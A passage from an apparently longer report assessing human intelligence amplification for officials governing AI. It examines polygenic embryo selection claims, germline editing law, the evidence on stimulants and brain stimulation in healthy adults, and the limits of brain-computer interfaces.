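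These are averages, and any one child may differ widely from them. In an optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues assumed average parents, ten embryos and a score that explained 15 per cent of the variance. The chosen child's IQ would most likely fall between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The child would still have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

Selected embryos would have taken too long to grow up, so the same researchers studied 28 large families whose children were already adults. They treated each family's children as if they had been embryos and simulated selecting the one with the highest score for height. That child was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The score predicted height far better than any score at the time predicted intelligence.

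### What the companies claim

Three American companies dominate discussion of the subject. Orchid tests embryos for diseases such as schizophrenia, Alzheimer's and cancer. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein's (2026) NPR report, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. The Astral Codex Ten article *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claims a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and for traits including eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

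Nucleus made the boldest claim in September 2026, when it announced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". As Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains, this is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents without a score would choose more or less at random, so the benefit of selection is the gap between the best embryo and an average one, which Nucleus's own white paper puts at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

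Those smaller figures agree with the formula. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, and the table gives 7.1 and 5.4 points for such a score. The 19 per cent is harder to assess. Nucleus tested the score on siblings of European ancestry who had taken a short verbal and numerical test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the score explains only about 11 per cent of the variance in the actual test results, and the gain from ten embryos falls to about 5.5 points.

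The adjustment is legitimate in principle, since errors in measuring a child's ability don't change the ability itself. It also removes much of the apparent conflict with Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent, if that ceiling applies to unadjusted test results. But it assumes that the short test is a noisy measure of general intelligence. If the test partly measures a narrower skill with words and numbers, parents would get less of the general intelligence they are paying for. Gusev also points out that when one person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two results differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the predicted gain.

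In the week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's finding is compatible with an average gain of several points, because selecting by a score can raise the average even if it usually misses the top child. The height score missed the tallest child in 21 of the 28 families. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised against any clinical use of what it called a "nascent and unproven technology".

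Parents can do little to check a company's figures. Live Science (2026) notes that scientists have not agreed on a standard of accuracy for embryo selection, and that little requires companies to disclose which studies their services rely on. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than from children born after selection. Even for disease, tests on real embryos have shown modest results. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared the embryo that would have been chosen using a breast cancer score with the one that would have been chosen using standard quality grading. The two usually differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the researchers could not say whether this would affect a child's health.

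### Stronger methods

A gain of 30 to 50 points would require far more selection than ten embryos allow. In vitro gametogenesis, which grows eggs from ordinary body cells, could produce more embryos, but even 100 would add only a few points to the gain from ten. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight regards the technique as a priority and thinks that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

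In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen describes three methods that could go much further:

- **Multiplex editing.** Scientists change many variants in a stem cell to the versions associated with higher intelligence, then use that cell to make a baby.
- **Iterated meiotic selection.** Meiosis is the division that makes eggs and sperm, and it shuffles a person's chromosomes. Scientists would make cells go through it in a dish, keep those with the best scores, combine them and repeat, thus fitting many generations of breeding into a few months.
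- **Chromosome selection.** Scientists pick the best-scoring copy of each chromosome from several cells and assemble the copies in one.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that repeated selection could raise a cell's score by more than 10 standard deviations for very roughly $100,000. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises it by about 1.1 standard deviations (1.54 / 1.41). He converts the gain in score into IQ using a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. The correlation between the two is the square root of 0.12, which is more than a third, so a gain of ten standard deviations on the score should raise IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

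His arithmetic is correct, though rounding makes his estimate slightly low; the unrounded gain is 52 points. The inputs are less certain. If the score's correlation with IQ is a quarter lower once the effect of family background is removed, the gain falls to 39 points. If a score explains 19 per cent of the variance in IQ between siblings, as Nucleus says, the same selection would yield 65 points. Raising IQ by seven standard deviations would take about 20 standard deviations of selection with the score that explains 12 per cent.

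The conversion also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up far beyond the observed range. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10²³ is ten or more standard deviations above the average, so no such person has ever lived. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose score for height was more than four standard deviations above the average, which is some evidence that scores remain informative well above the average. But a trait that rises steadily for the first four standard deviations may level off before the tenth, or the brain may fail in some way not seen with any existing genome.

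Another problem with editing is that many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves and are only markers for nearby variants that do. This hardly matters when scientists select whole chromosomes, because neighbouring variants are inherited together, but editing only the marker would achieve nothing.

Benson-Tilsen himself discusses why large gains might have drawbacks. If evolution could have made people more intelligent by a simple change and did not, the change probably had some disadvantage. He replies that natural selection was limited, that it favored reproduction rather than intelligence, and that some old disadvantages hardly matter now. For example, a brain that burned more energy would once have been dangerous in a famine, but the extra energy would hardly matter for most people today.

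The main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA and on the proteins the DNA winds around. These marks help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry special patterns that a healthy embryo needs. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish lacks them, so an embryo made from it might die or develop abnormally even if every gene were ideal. Scientists don't fully know what the right state is, and they can't reliably produce it in an edited cell. Benson-Tilsen calls producing it the main bottleneck. Chromosomes taken from natural eggs or sperm already carry the correct marks, so chromosome selection might avoid part of the difficulty.

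### Editing companies and the law

Editing an embryo's DNA is called germline editing because the changes pass to its descendants. Two American companies that appeared in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, want to develop it for use in people. Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million. Both say they intend to prevent serious inherited disease, for which a single edit may be enough. Success would show how to edit an embryo safely, but not how to make the hundreds of edits that a large gain in intelligence would require.

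The leading scientific countries do not allow clinics to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual funding law since 2015 to stop the agency from considering trials of the procedure. British law forbids clinics from implanting an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention prohibits germline editing in the states that have ratified it. Germany has not ratified it but has its own criminal ban.

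The law on selection is looser and varies more. American parents can buy IQ predictions for their embryos with little interference, while much of Europe permits embryo testing only when there is a high risk of a serious medical condition, as Karavani and colleagues report. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, suggests that governments consider prohibiting selection by polygenic score, though they might eventually allow cautious use against serious diseases that appear later in life.

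### Objections and replies

Many genes have several effects, so selecting for one trait changes others. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders, but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Breeders who selected dairy cattle for milk and chickens for growth gave them serious health problems. Supporters can reply that a few IQ points imply only a small change in any other trait, and that parents can select for health as well. This is a fair defence of choosing among ten embryos, but selection of ten standard deviations is about nine times stronger, and side effects too small to detect in the first case might be severe in the second.

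Scientists also understand these scores less well than the companies' precise figures suggest. Gusev discusses a UK Biobank study in which the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability correlated negatively (about −0.59) with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that help a child who inherits them tend to hinder the child when only the parents carry them. Gusev thinks an unidentified bias is the more likely explanation, and the same bias may distort the weights that companies use to rank embryos.

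Benson-Tilsen concedes that an embryo can't consent, but answers that its makers could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. Another reply is that no child consents to its genes, and that a child who objected to selection would not have existed if the parents had chosen a different embryo. This reply is weaker for editing, because the same embryo might have developed without the changes, and someone harmed by an edit could reasonably complain about the people who made it.

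Other critics worry about how parents will treat the child. Ishii warns of false expectations and of parents who regard children as products. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies press parents to make their children compete from the start of life. Ambitious parents behaved like this long before genetic screening, but a family that has paid for a clever child may be particularly hard on one whose IQ turns out to be 95. With a one-in-four chance of a below-average child, families would often be in this position.

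The charge of eugenics recalls Francis Galton, who wanted to breed people for intelligence, and the governments that later sterilised people against their will. Defenders of embryo selection reply that parents now make the choice and the state compels nobody. This defence is weaker when the purpose is better government, because a state that wanted cleverer officials would have its own reason to encourage some births over others. Subsidies or social pressure could influence parents without legal compulsion.

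Access is already unequal. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* puts the price of Nucleus's original embryo service at $5,999, on top of the cost of IVF. An article from UC Davis cites prices of up to $50,000 for services that promise to screen for IQ, and quotes the historian Emily Klancher Merchant as saying that technology elites are particularly keen on them. Even if prices fell or public health services offered the tests free, people of different ancestries would not benefit equally, because the scores would still work best for people like those in the original studies, who are mostly of European descent.

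### What this could mean for government a generation later

A few extra IQ points would barely alter a country's politics. Suppose 1 per cent of the children born each year gained 5 points, a generous figure. The average IQ of their generation would rise by a twentieth of a point. The share of selected children with IQs above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260, but the country would have less than 2 per cent more people at that level. A ministry could gain more by recruiting capable people whom it now overlooks.

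A gain of several standard deviations could greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. In a country with 3.5 million births a year, about 1,500 of the children would ordinarily have IQs above 150. If 10,000 more were born each year from cells selected for a 50-point gain, and the method worked as Benson-Tilsen hopes, about 5,000 of them would also have IQs above 150, making up more than three quarters of all children born that year who did. At his estimate of $100,000 each, the cell selection would cost $1 billion a year, which a rich state could afford to cover for all participants.

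These children would be old enough to hold office some time after the middle of the century, and could then make up many of a government's best analysts. They would mainly help governments notice problems and judge options. Their intelligence would not necessarily make them better at cooperating, and it would not give regulators the power to enter laboratories.

They could also make agreement harder. If only wealthy families used the method, most of the country's most able candidates for technical posts would come from those families, and voters might doubt that such officials understood or represented them. Legislators would have to oversee experts whose reasoning they could not always follow, a difficulty they already face with advanced AI. A country that banned the method might suspect one that allowed it of seeking a lasting advantage, and want limits on enhancement in return for agreeing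 to limits on AI.

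## Stimulant drugs and brain stimulation in healthy adults

Stimulant drugs start to work within an hour or two, and a session of electrical brain stimulation takes about half an hour. Unlike embryo selection, these methods could help the officials who are making decisions about AI now. But the drugs were developed for people who are ill or exhausted, and may do much less for someone who is healthy and rested.

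### How the drugs act

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. American doctors prescribe dextroamphetamine for both conditions.

A nerve cell signals to its neighbour by releasing a chemical into the gap between them, then ends the signal by pumping the chemical back. Two of these chemicals, dopamine and norepinephrine, help regulate motivation and alertness. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine pump and, more weakly, the norepinephrine pump, so both chemicals stay in the gap longer. Dextroamphetamine also blocks the dopamine pump and makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump weakly and affects several other chemicals.

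Nobody knows exactly how these changes would improve thinking. One theory is that performance rises with the level of these chemicals up to a point and then falls. People with ADHD may start well below the best level and so could gain a lot from a stimulant, while healthy people may already be close to it.

### Small gains on laboratory tests

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy people who were not short of sleep. The table gives the main effects in standard deviations and as the number of people an average performer in a group of 100 would overtake if nobody else took the drug.

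| Drug | Ability tested | Effect (SD) | People overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | All tests together | 0.12 | 5 |
| Modafinil | Updating information held in memory | 0.28 | 11 |
| Methylphenidate | All tests together | 0.21 | 8 |
| Methylphenidate | Recall | 0.43 | 17 |
| Methylphenidate | Sustained attention | 0.42 | 16 |
| Methylphenidate | Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 11 |
| Dextroamphetamine | All tests together | 0.21 (not significant) | 8 |

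On the IQ scale, the overall effects of modafinil and methylphenidate would be about 2 and 3 points, respectively. These effects last only until the dose wears off, and they are a tenth or less of the 30 points at which strong intelligence amplification begins. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, which combined 19 trials, found a smaller effect for modafinil of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points.

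Methylphenidate's effect on recall is unlikely to be due to chance, though it comes from only four studies. Modafinil's effect on memory updating is less reliable, because Roberts and colleagues tested eight abilities, which makes a chance finding more likely, and because removing a single study can change the result. They also could not get usable data from 22 published papers, many of which had found no effect, so the true averages may be lower.

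Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve thinking, but their figures don't quite show this. Their estimate of its overall effect is the same as their estimate for methylphenidate, and its margin of error runs from slight harm to a gain of nearly half a standard deviation. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many tests, but was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

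### Chess against the clock

Playing chess is somewhat closer to weighing a policy than remembering a list of words is, since players have to plan ahead and choose between options in limited time. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male players each of these drugs and a placebo on different days, without telling them which they were taking. The players took two doses a day, each of 200 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of methylphenidate or 200 mg of caffeine. Each day they played twenty games against a computer program set to their own strength. They had 15 minutes for all their moves in a game, and lost if they ran out.

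All three drugs made the players slower. According to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, players averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs, compared with 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo. They therefore lost more games on time, and over all 3,059 games the drugs made no significant difference to their scores.

The researchers then removed the 183 games lost on time. In the other 2,876, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. Both drugs also had a significant effect when the researchers adjusted for game length. McClain's *Proven* (2017), an article for a chess website, reports adjusted improvements of 15 per cent for modafinil and 13 per cent for methylphenidate. These are percentages of the player's usual score, so someone who normally scored 50 per cent against the program would score about 57 per cent.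 ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society behind the journal, reports a smaller gain of about 5 percentage points, roughly the advantage of playing white in every game.

Removing the games lost on time may have produced part of this gain. Suppose a player wins 50 games and loses 50, and a drug only slows him down, so that five of his 50 losses come on time instead of by checkmate. Leaving out those five games raises his win rate from 50 to 52.6 per cent (50 of 95), although he has won no more games.

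The trial could still have missed a small benefit. Each treatment had only about 765 games, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of two percentage points between treatments. McClain says in a comment under his article that the players scored higher on the drugs even with the time losses included, but not by enough to rule out chance.

McClain quotes the researchers' conclusion that the drugs made players more able or willing to keep thinking, but did not improve the quality of thought per minute. If that is right, an official with no deadline might get the same benefit by setting aside another half hour, while one who has to decide before a vote might do worse on the drug. Klaus Lieb, one of the trial's leaders, told McClain that the games had been too short and that other researchers needed to repeat the trial with longer ones.

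### More effort on the knapsack problem

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested whether extra effort helps with a problem that requires a systematic approach. In the knapsack problem, a person chooses from items of different weights and values to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The obvious method is to start with the items worth most per kilogram, but this can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the choices are a 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. The 6 kg item is worth most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. Taking the two 5 kg items instead gives £100. A regulator deciding which inspections to pay for from a fixed budget has a similar problem.

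Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session, they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and waited 90 minutes. They then tried eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items can be combined in 4,096 ways, so trying combinations at random was unlikely to work.

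The participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of their knapsacks was significantly lower on the drugs, but apparently by only about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value. Their effort changed much more. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and made six more moves (adding or removing an item). Dextroamphetamine added 19 seconds and seven moves. The increases with modafinil were smaller and may have been due to chance.

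Bowman and colleagues also found that all three drugs reduced the average value added by each move. That measure probably exaggerates the harm, since anyone who makes more moves and ends with the same total must gain less per move. The first full knapsack each person put together is better evidence. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that people were choosing less systematically from the start. The researchers think the drugs make a reward feel larger and the effort feel smaller, so people keep trying but are no better at deciding what to try.

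The drugs also seemed to affect strong and weak performers differently. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. If larger trials confirm this, a ministry would be unwise to give stimulants to its best analysts. But this was one trial of 40 young people who took single doses at the high end of medical practice and had never taken such drugs before. Regular users might learn to direct the extra effort better.

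The drugs may have looked more helpful in the chess trial because chess players have years of practice at using extra thinking time well, while participants in the knapsack trial were not told whether their answers were right. The knapsack participants' scores on standard tests of reaction time, planning and memory did not predict how a drug would affect their work on the knapsack problems. The small gains that Roberts and colleagues found on similar tests may therefore be a poor guide to how a drug would affect complicated work.

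### Weak currents through the scalp

Electrical stimulation can target part of the brain, whereas a drug reaches all of it. An operator places electrodes on the scalp and passes a current between them, usually of one or two milliamps. The part that gets through the skull is too weak to make resting nerve cells fire, but it may bring them closer to firing. The current is steady in transcranial direct current stimulation, while in transcranial random noise stimulation it alternates rapidly at constantly changing frequencies.

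A little random noise can make a faint signal easier to detect. If a signal is just too weak to make a cell fire, the noise may push it over the threshold. This effect, called stochastic resonance, is one of several proposed explanations for the results of noise stimulation.

Researchers disagree about whether a single session of brain stimulation improves healthy people's thinking. Some experiments have found gains, but studies differ in electrode placement, task and participants' existing skill, and people respond differently to the same current. A gain in one ability may also come with a loss in another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, while stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

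Repeated sessions combined with training may have a better chance of working. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) taught 72 young adults new arithmetic problems for 30 minutes a day over five days. Participants solved some problems by applying a rule and memorised the answers to others. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 24. One group received noise stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. Another received it over the parietal cortex, further back. The third wore electrodes but received only sham stimulation.

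The group stimulated at the front of the brain solved the rule-based problems significantly faster than the sham group, but did no better on the memorised ones. An earlier experiment, *Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition Using Cognitive Training*, had reported gains in both. The 2025 results imply that on the first day the sham group took 2.9 seconds to answer and the frontal group was about 0.45 seconds faster, a gap that shrank to about 0.12 seconds by the fifth day. The shrinkage may be due to chance, or stimulation may only have helped people reach the same level sooner. The parietal group's gain was smaller and not significant, but the difference between the two stimulated groups was well within the margin of error.

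The stimulation mostly benefited people whose frontal and parietal areas were only weakly connected before training. In the sham group, such people learned more slowly than others, but with stimulation at the front of the brain they did at least as well as those with stronger connections. The same stimulation seemed to make some people worse, depending on how their brain connections and chemistry changed during the week. It might therefore help a struggling learner more than a senior official who is already good at the work, and the official would need a brain scan to find out whether it was likely to help. Zacharopoulos and colleagues say that future studies should test how long the benefit lasts and whether it has practical value outside the laboratory.

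### Tired officials and real decisions

Stimulants are more useful to people who have gone without sleep. Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues (2010) found in *Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* that modafinil helped such people stay awake and preserved their memory and control of attention better than a placebo did. But repeated doses did not stop their thinking from getting worse as they went longer without sleep, and may have made them overconfident. In one experiment described in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, ten pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours rated themselves more alert and confident with modafinil, but these ratings can't show whether their judgement improved.

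Modafinil might therefore help a negotiator through one all-night session on an AI treaty, but not through a week of them. Overconfidence would be particularly dangerous there, because an exhausted negotiator who feels alert may sign a bad clause instead of asking to postpone the decision. A government can avoid much of this risk by sending a second team and letting the first one sleep. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of drug and non-drug methods, concludes that drugs improve thinking no more than sleep, exercise or computer training do. Sleep also doesn't carry the risk of dependence that Lieb warns of with repeated stimulant use.

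None of these trials tested officials on real policy decisions. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of planning and decision-making, which *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* reviewed. Stimulants made people somewhat more accurate on tests of mental speed. They made people neither better nor worse at planning or at making advantageous decisions, but few studies had examined these abilities. A ministry could run its own trial by asking analysts to make forecasts on a drug and on a placebo, then comparing their accuracy. It should not rely on the analysts' own impressions, because Roberts and colleagues found that users think these drugs work better than the evidence shows.

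## Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Unlike a stimulant, which makes the whole brain more alert, a BCI exchanges particular information with the brain, such as the direction in which someone is trying to move a hand. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). These devices have helped people with paralysis use computers, move robotic arms and communicate. Some founders of BCI companies also hope that healthy people will use the devices to keep up with AI.

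### The case for a faster link

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, a company founded by Elon Musk. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said Neuralink's long-term aim was to "improve the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication", bandwidth being the number of bits of information sent per second. He argued that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for people to speak, because it could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second while they managed only a few bits. "It's like talking to a tree," he said, a remark that Fortune (2024) dates to 2 August 2024.

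Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. By his own figures, people still could not keep up, because an AI communicating at a terabit per second would be a million times faster than a person with a megabit link. A faster link would therefore be worth having only if it helped people direct or understand AI.

Merge Labs, a rival company that announced $252 million of funding on 15 January 2026, puts more weight on understanding. Its co-founder Alex Blania said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that people must find a way to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and "understand things better". He considers a device for this "equally important as AGI itself". Another co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, said the company wants to connect with the brain "at larger bandwidth" and on as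 large a scale as possible.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has invested in it. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman gave a different reason for joining humans to machines. He thought that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". But a fast link between humans and machines doesn't give them the same goals.

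### How a decoder works

An implanted BCI turns brain activity into movement or text in five steps:

1. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls the lost ability. For a cursor this is usually the motor cortex, which controls movement, and for speech it is an area involved in speaking.
2. When a neuron fires, its voltage changes for about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode picks up this pulse, along with noise from other cells.
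3. The implant or a computer measures how much activity each electrode picks up in each short interval.
4. The patient tries to make a series of known movements or say known words, and a learning program finds which patterns of activity go with which attempts. The trained program is called a decoder.
5. The decoder estimates from new activity what the patient is trying to do, and moves the cursor or produces the words. The patient sees or hears the result and can correct it.

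Suppose one neuron fires 30 times a second when a patient tries to move right and 10 times when the patient tries to move left. A rate of 25 suggests the patient is trying to move right, but the neuron's rate varies at random. Averaging 100 such neurons would cut the random error to a tenth of its size, if their errors were independent. More electrodes can therefore make a decoder more reliable even when the patient only wants to send "left" or "right".

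Speech decoders commonly estimate the sounds first and then use a language model to choose the most likely words, so part of the finished sentence comes from the model's predictions. This greatly helps a patient order coffee, but it might cause problems when a minister dictates the terms of an agreement, because the most likely words may not be the ones the minister intended.

Electrodes work best right beside neurons, but Core Memory notes that pushing them deeper can damage tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal over time. In Neuralink's first patient, the threads carrying the electrodes pulled back from the brain, and Musk said only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. Neuralink then made changes, and the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

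### What patients have regained

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. He used to control a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth (Vance, *The Merge*, LIFE magazine). On 28 January 2024 he received the implant, which lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026. It reported that some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters. Several controlled a cursor as fast as an average able-bodied person with a mouse, at 8 to 10 bits per second, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. The company also said it had recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. These are its own figures, and they emphasise the best performances. The typing speed is hard to judge without an error rate, because correcting mistakes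 can make typing much slower.

Other researchers decode speech. According to Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), which cites the implant described in Willett and colleagues' *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), recent systems can decode attempted speech at high rates. Inner speech is harder to decode well, because the system has to separate words the patient wants to say from words the patient is reading silently or holding back. In Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, participants originally had to press a button to start and stop the decoder, but engineers have since built a prototype that detects when a participant is trying to speak, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*.

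All these results involve restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. An implant that produces 40 words a minute can transform the life of someone who can't speak, but a healthy official already speaks at about 150. The cursor results come closest to exceeding normal performance, though they are compared with average mouse users, not experts.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that the trial will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Neuralink had already worked with more than 30 participants. But Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips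 in Human Brain*, notes that the device remains investigational and that a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market. Evidence that surgery is worth the risk for someone with ALS would also not show that it is for a healthy civil servant. Musk would consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the device for years with minimal risk.

### Is bandwidth the limit?

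Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), surveyed how much information people handle in tasks as different as typing, perceiving and remembering. As Jiang explains, they measured how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it does not. The rate was about 10 bits per second across these tasks.

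We can put other activities on roughly the same scale. English text is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, so a five-letter word carries about five. The speeds in the table are typical, except for the best typing speed Neuralink reports and the megabit Musk forecast.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with a Neuralink implant | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
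| Speaking | 150 | 12.5 |
| Reading silently | 250 | 21 |
| Using a megabit link | 12 million | 1 million |

The cursor scores don't belong in this table. Picking one square out of 1,024 counts as 10 bits, so a person who picks one correctly every second scores 10 bits per second. But in a typical test the computer shows which square to pick, so the score measures how precisely someone can point and is weak evidence of how fast they can decide what they want.

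Musk calculated that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words). He was treating each token as one bit. A token carries more than that, but his conclusion is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words in a day produces about 80,000 bits, or just under one per second. Yet those words take less than two hours to say. If the speed of speech were the main limit on how much people communicate, we might expect them to talk for more of the day.

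The strongest objection to the 10-bit estimate is that every measurement behind it comes from people using their natural bodies, which may be what limits the rate. People might form plans or sentences much faster than they can express them, and an implant might transmit what the body can't. Jiang accepts that the size of any such gap is an open empirical question. But the rate is similar in tasks that use very different senses and movements, which suggests a common limit inside the brain. Jiang also argues that the brain evolved to run a body at the body's pace, so it would have little use for plans formed thousands of times faster than anyone could carry them out.

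Another reply is that 10 bits can convey a great deal. Two old colleagues can settle a matter in four words because they share years of background, and Musk makes a similar point about memes, which call up many associations at once. This is true, but it weakens the case for implants, because an AI system that has read the files can also act on a few words.

Bandwidth matters even less once we count the time people spend thinking. In an hour of work with an AI model, an official might spend five minutes giving it instructions, 15 reading its answers and 40 thinking about them. An implant that made the instructions instantaneous would save 8 per cent of the hour. If it also halved the reading time, it would save 21 per cent, but the 40 minutes of thinking would remain. A commenter on *LessWrong*, replying to the essay *We have to Upgrade*, similarly argues that an AI trying to help would understand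 ordinary speech very well, and that people's thinking speed is the tighter limit.

Musk also conceded that slow communication has a benefit, because people who can say only a little have to work out what matters most. He expects people to become more verbose as their data rate rises. This might be a drawback for ministers, who already complain of too much paperwork.

### Attempts to add an ability

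Researchers have done much less to give people abilities they never had. One approach is a memory prosthesis, which stimulates the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories. Researchers have tried such devices in people with epilepsy, some of whom already need electrodes in that area so that doctors can locate their seizures. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so an improvement in these patients may be a partial recovery of what they lost, and it is weak evidence of how much a healthy person would gain. An official with a good memory also has less to gain than a patient, because most things are already recorded in files.

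A second approach is to connect people's brains to one another, as an experimental system called BrainNet did with three people. A link that can only signal yes or no gives the receiver no more information than a nod would. To be useful to negotiators or analysts, a link would have to accurately convey something they couldn't easily put into words.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen is doubtful about connecting brains to computers, because programmers don't know what code would be useful to a thinking brain. He would rather connect neurons to other neurons, which organise themselves. White matter, the long fibres joining distant parts of the brain, fills about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. He infers that wiring that uses so many resources must be important for thinking, so surgeons might add more of it by putting electrodes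 in several areas of one brain and connecting them with artificial cables.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that this would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Musk said that about 400 electrodes were giving signals in Neuralink's second patient, so a million would be 2,500 times as many. The million is a guess, and Benson-Tilsen calls for a better-researched comparison between nerve fibres and wires. But if the true number is at least a tenth of his estimate, the implants now in trials have far too few connections to make anyone much cleverer.

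He argues that adding more electrodes of the present kind would be dangerous because they kill more neurons than they record. If each one killed ten neurons, a million electrodes would kill ten million. That is only about one in 8,600 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but the losses would be concentrated in the tissue the electrodes are meant to connect. Artificial links would also lack some of the two-way signalling between natural neurons, which may matter for learning.

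Benson-Tilsen says that connecting two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, which would bring it close to what implants can now provide. He thinks this alone makes it worth trying, but he isn't sure that two connected people would be much better at philosophical problems than two people talking.

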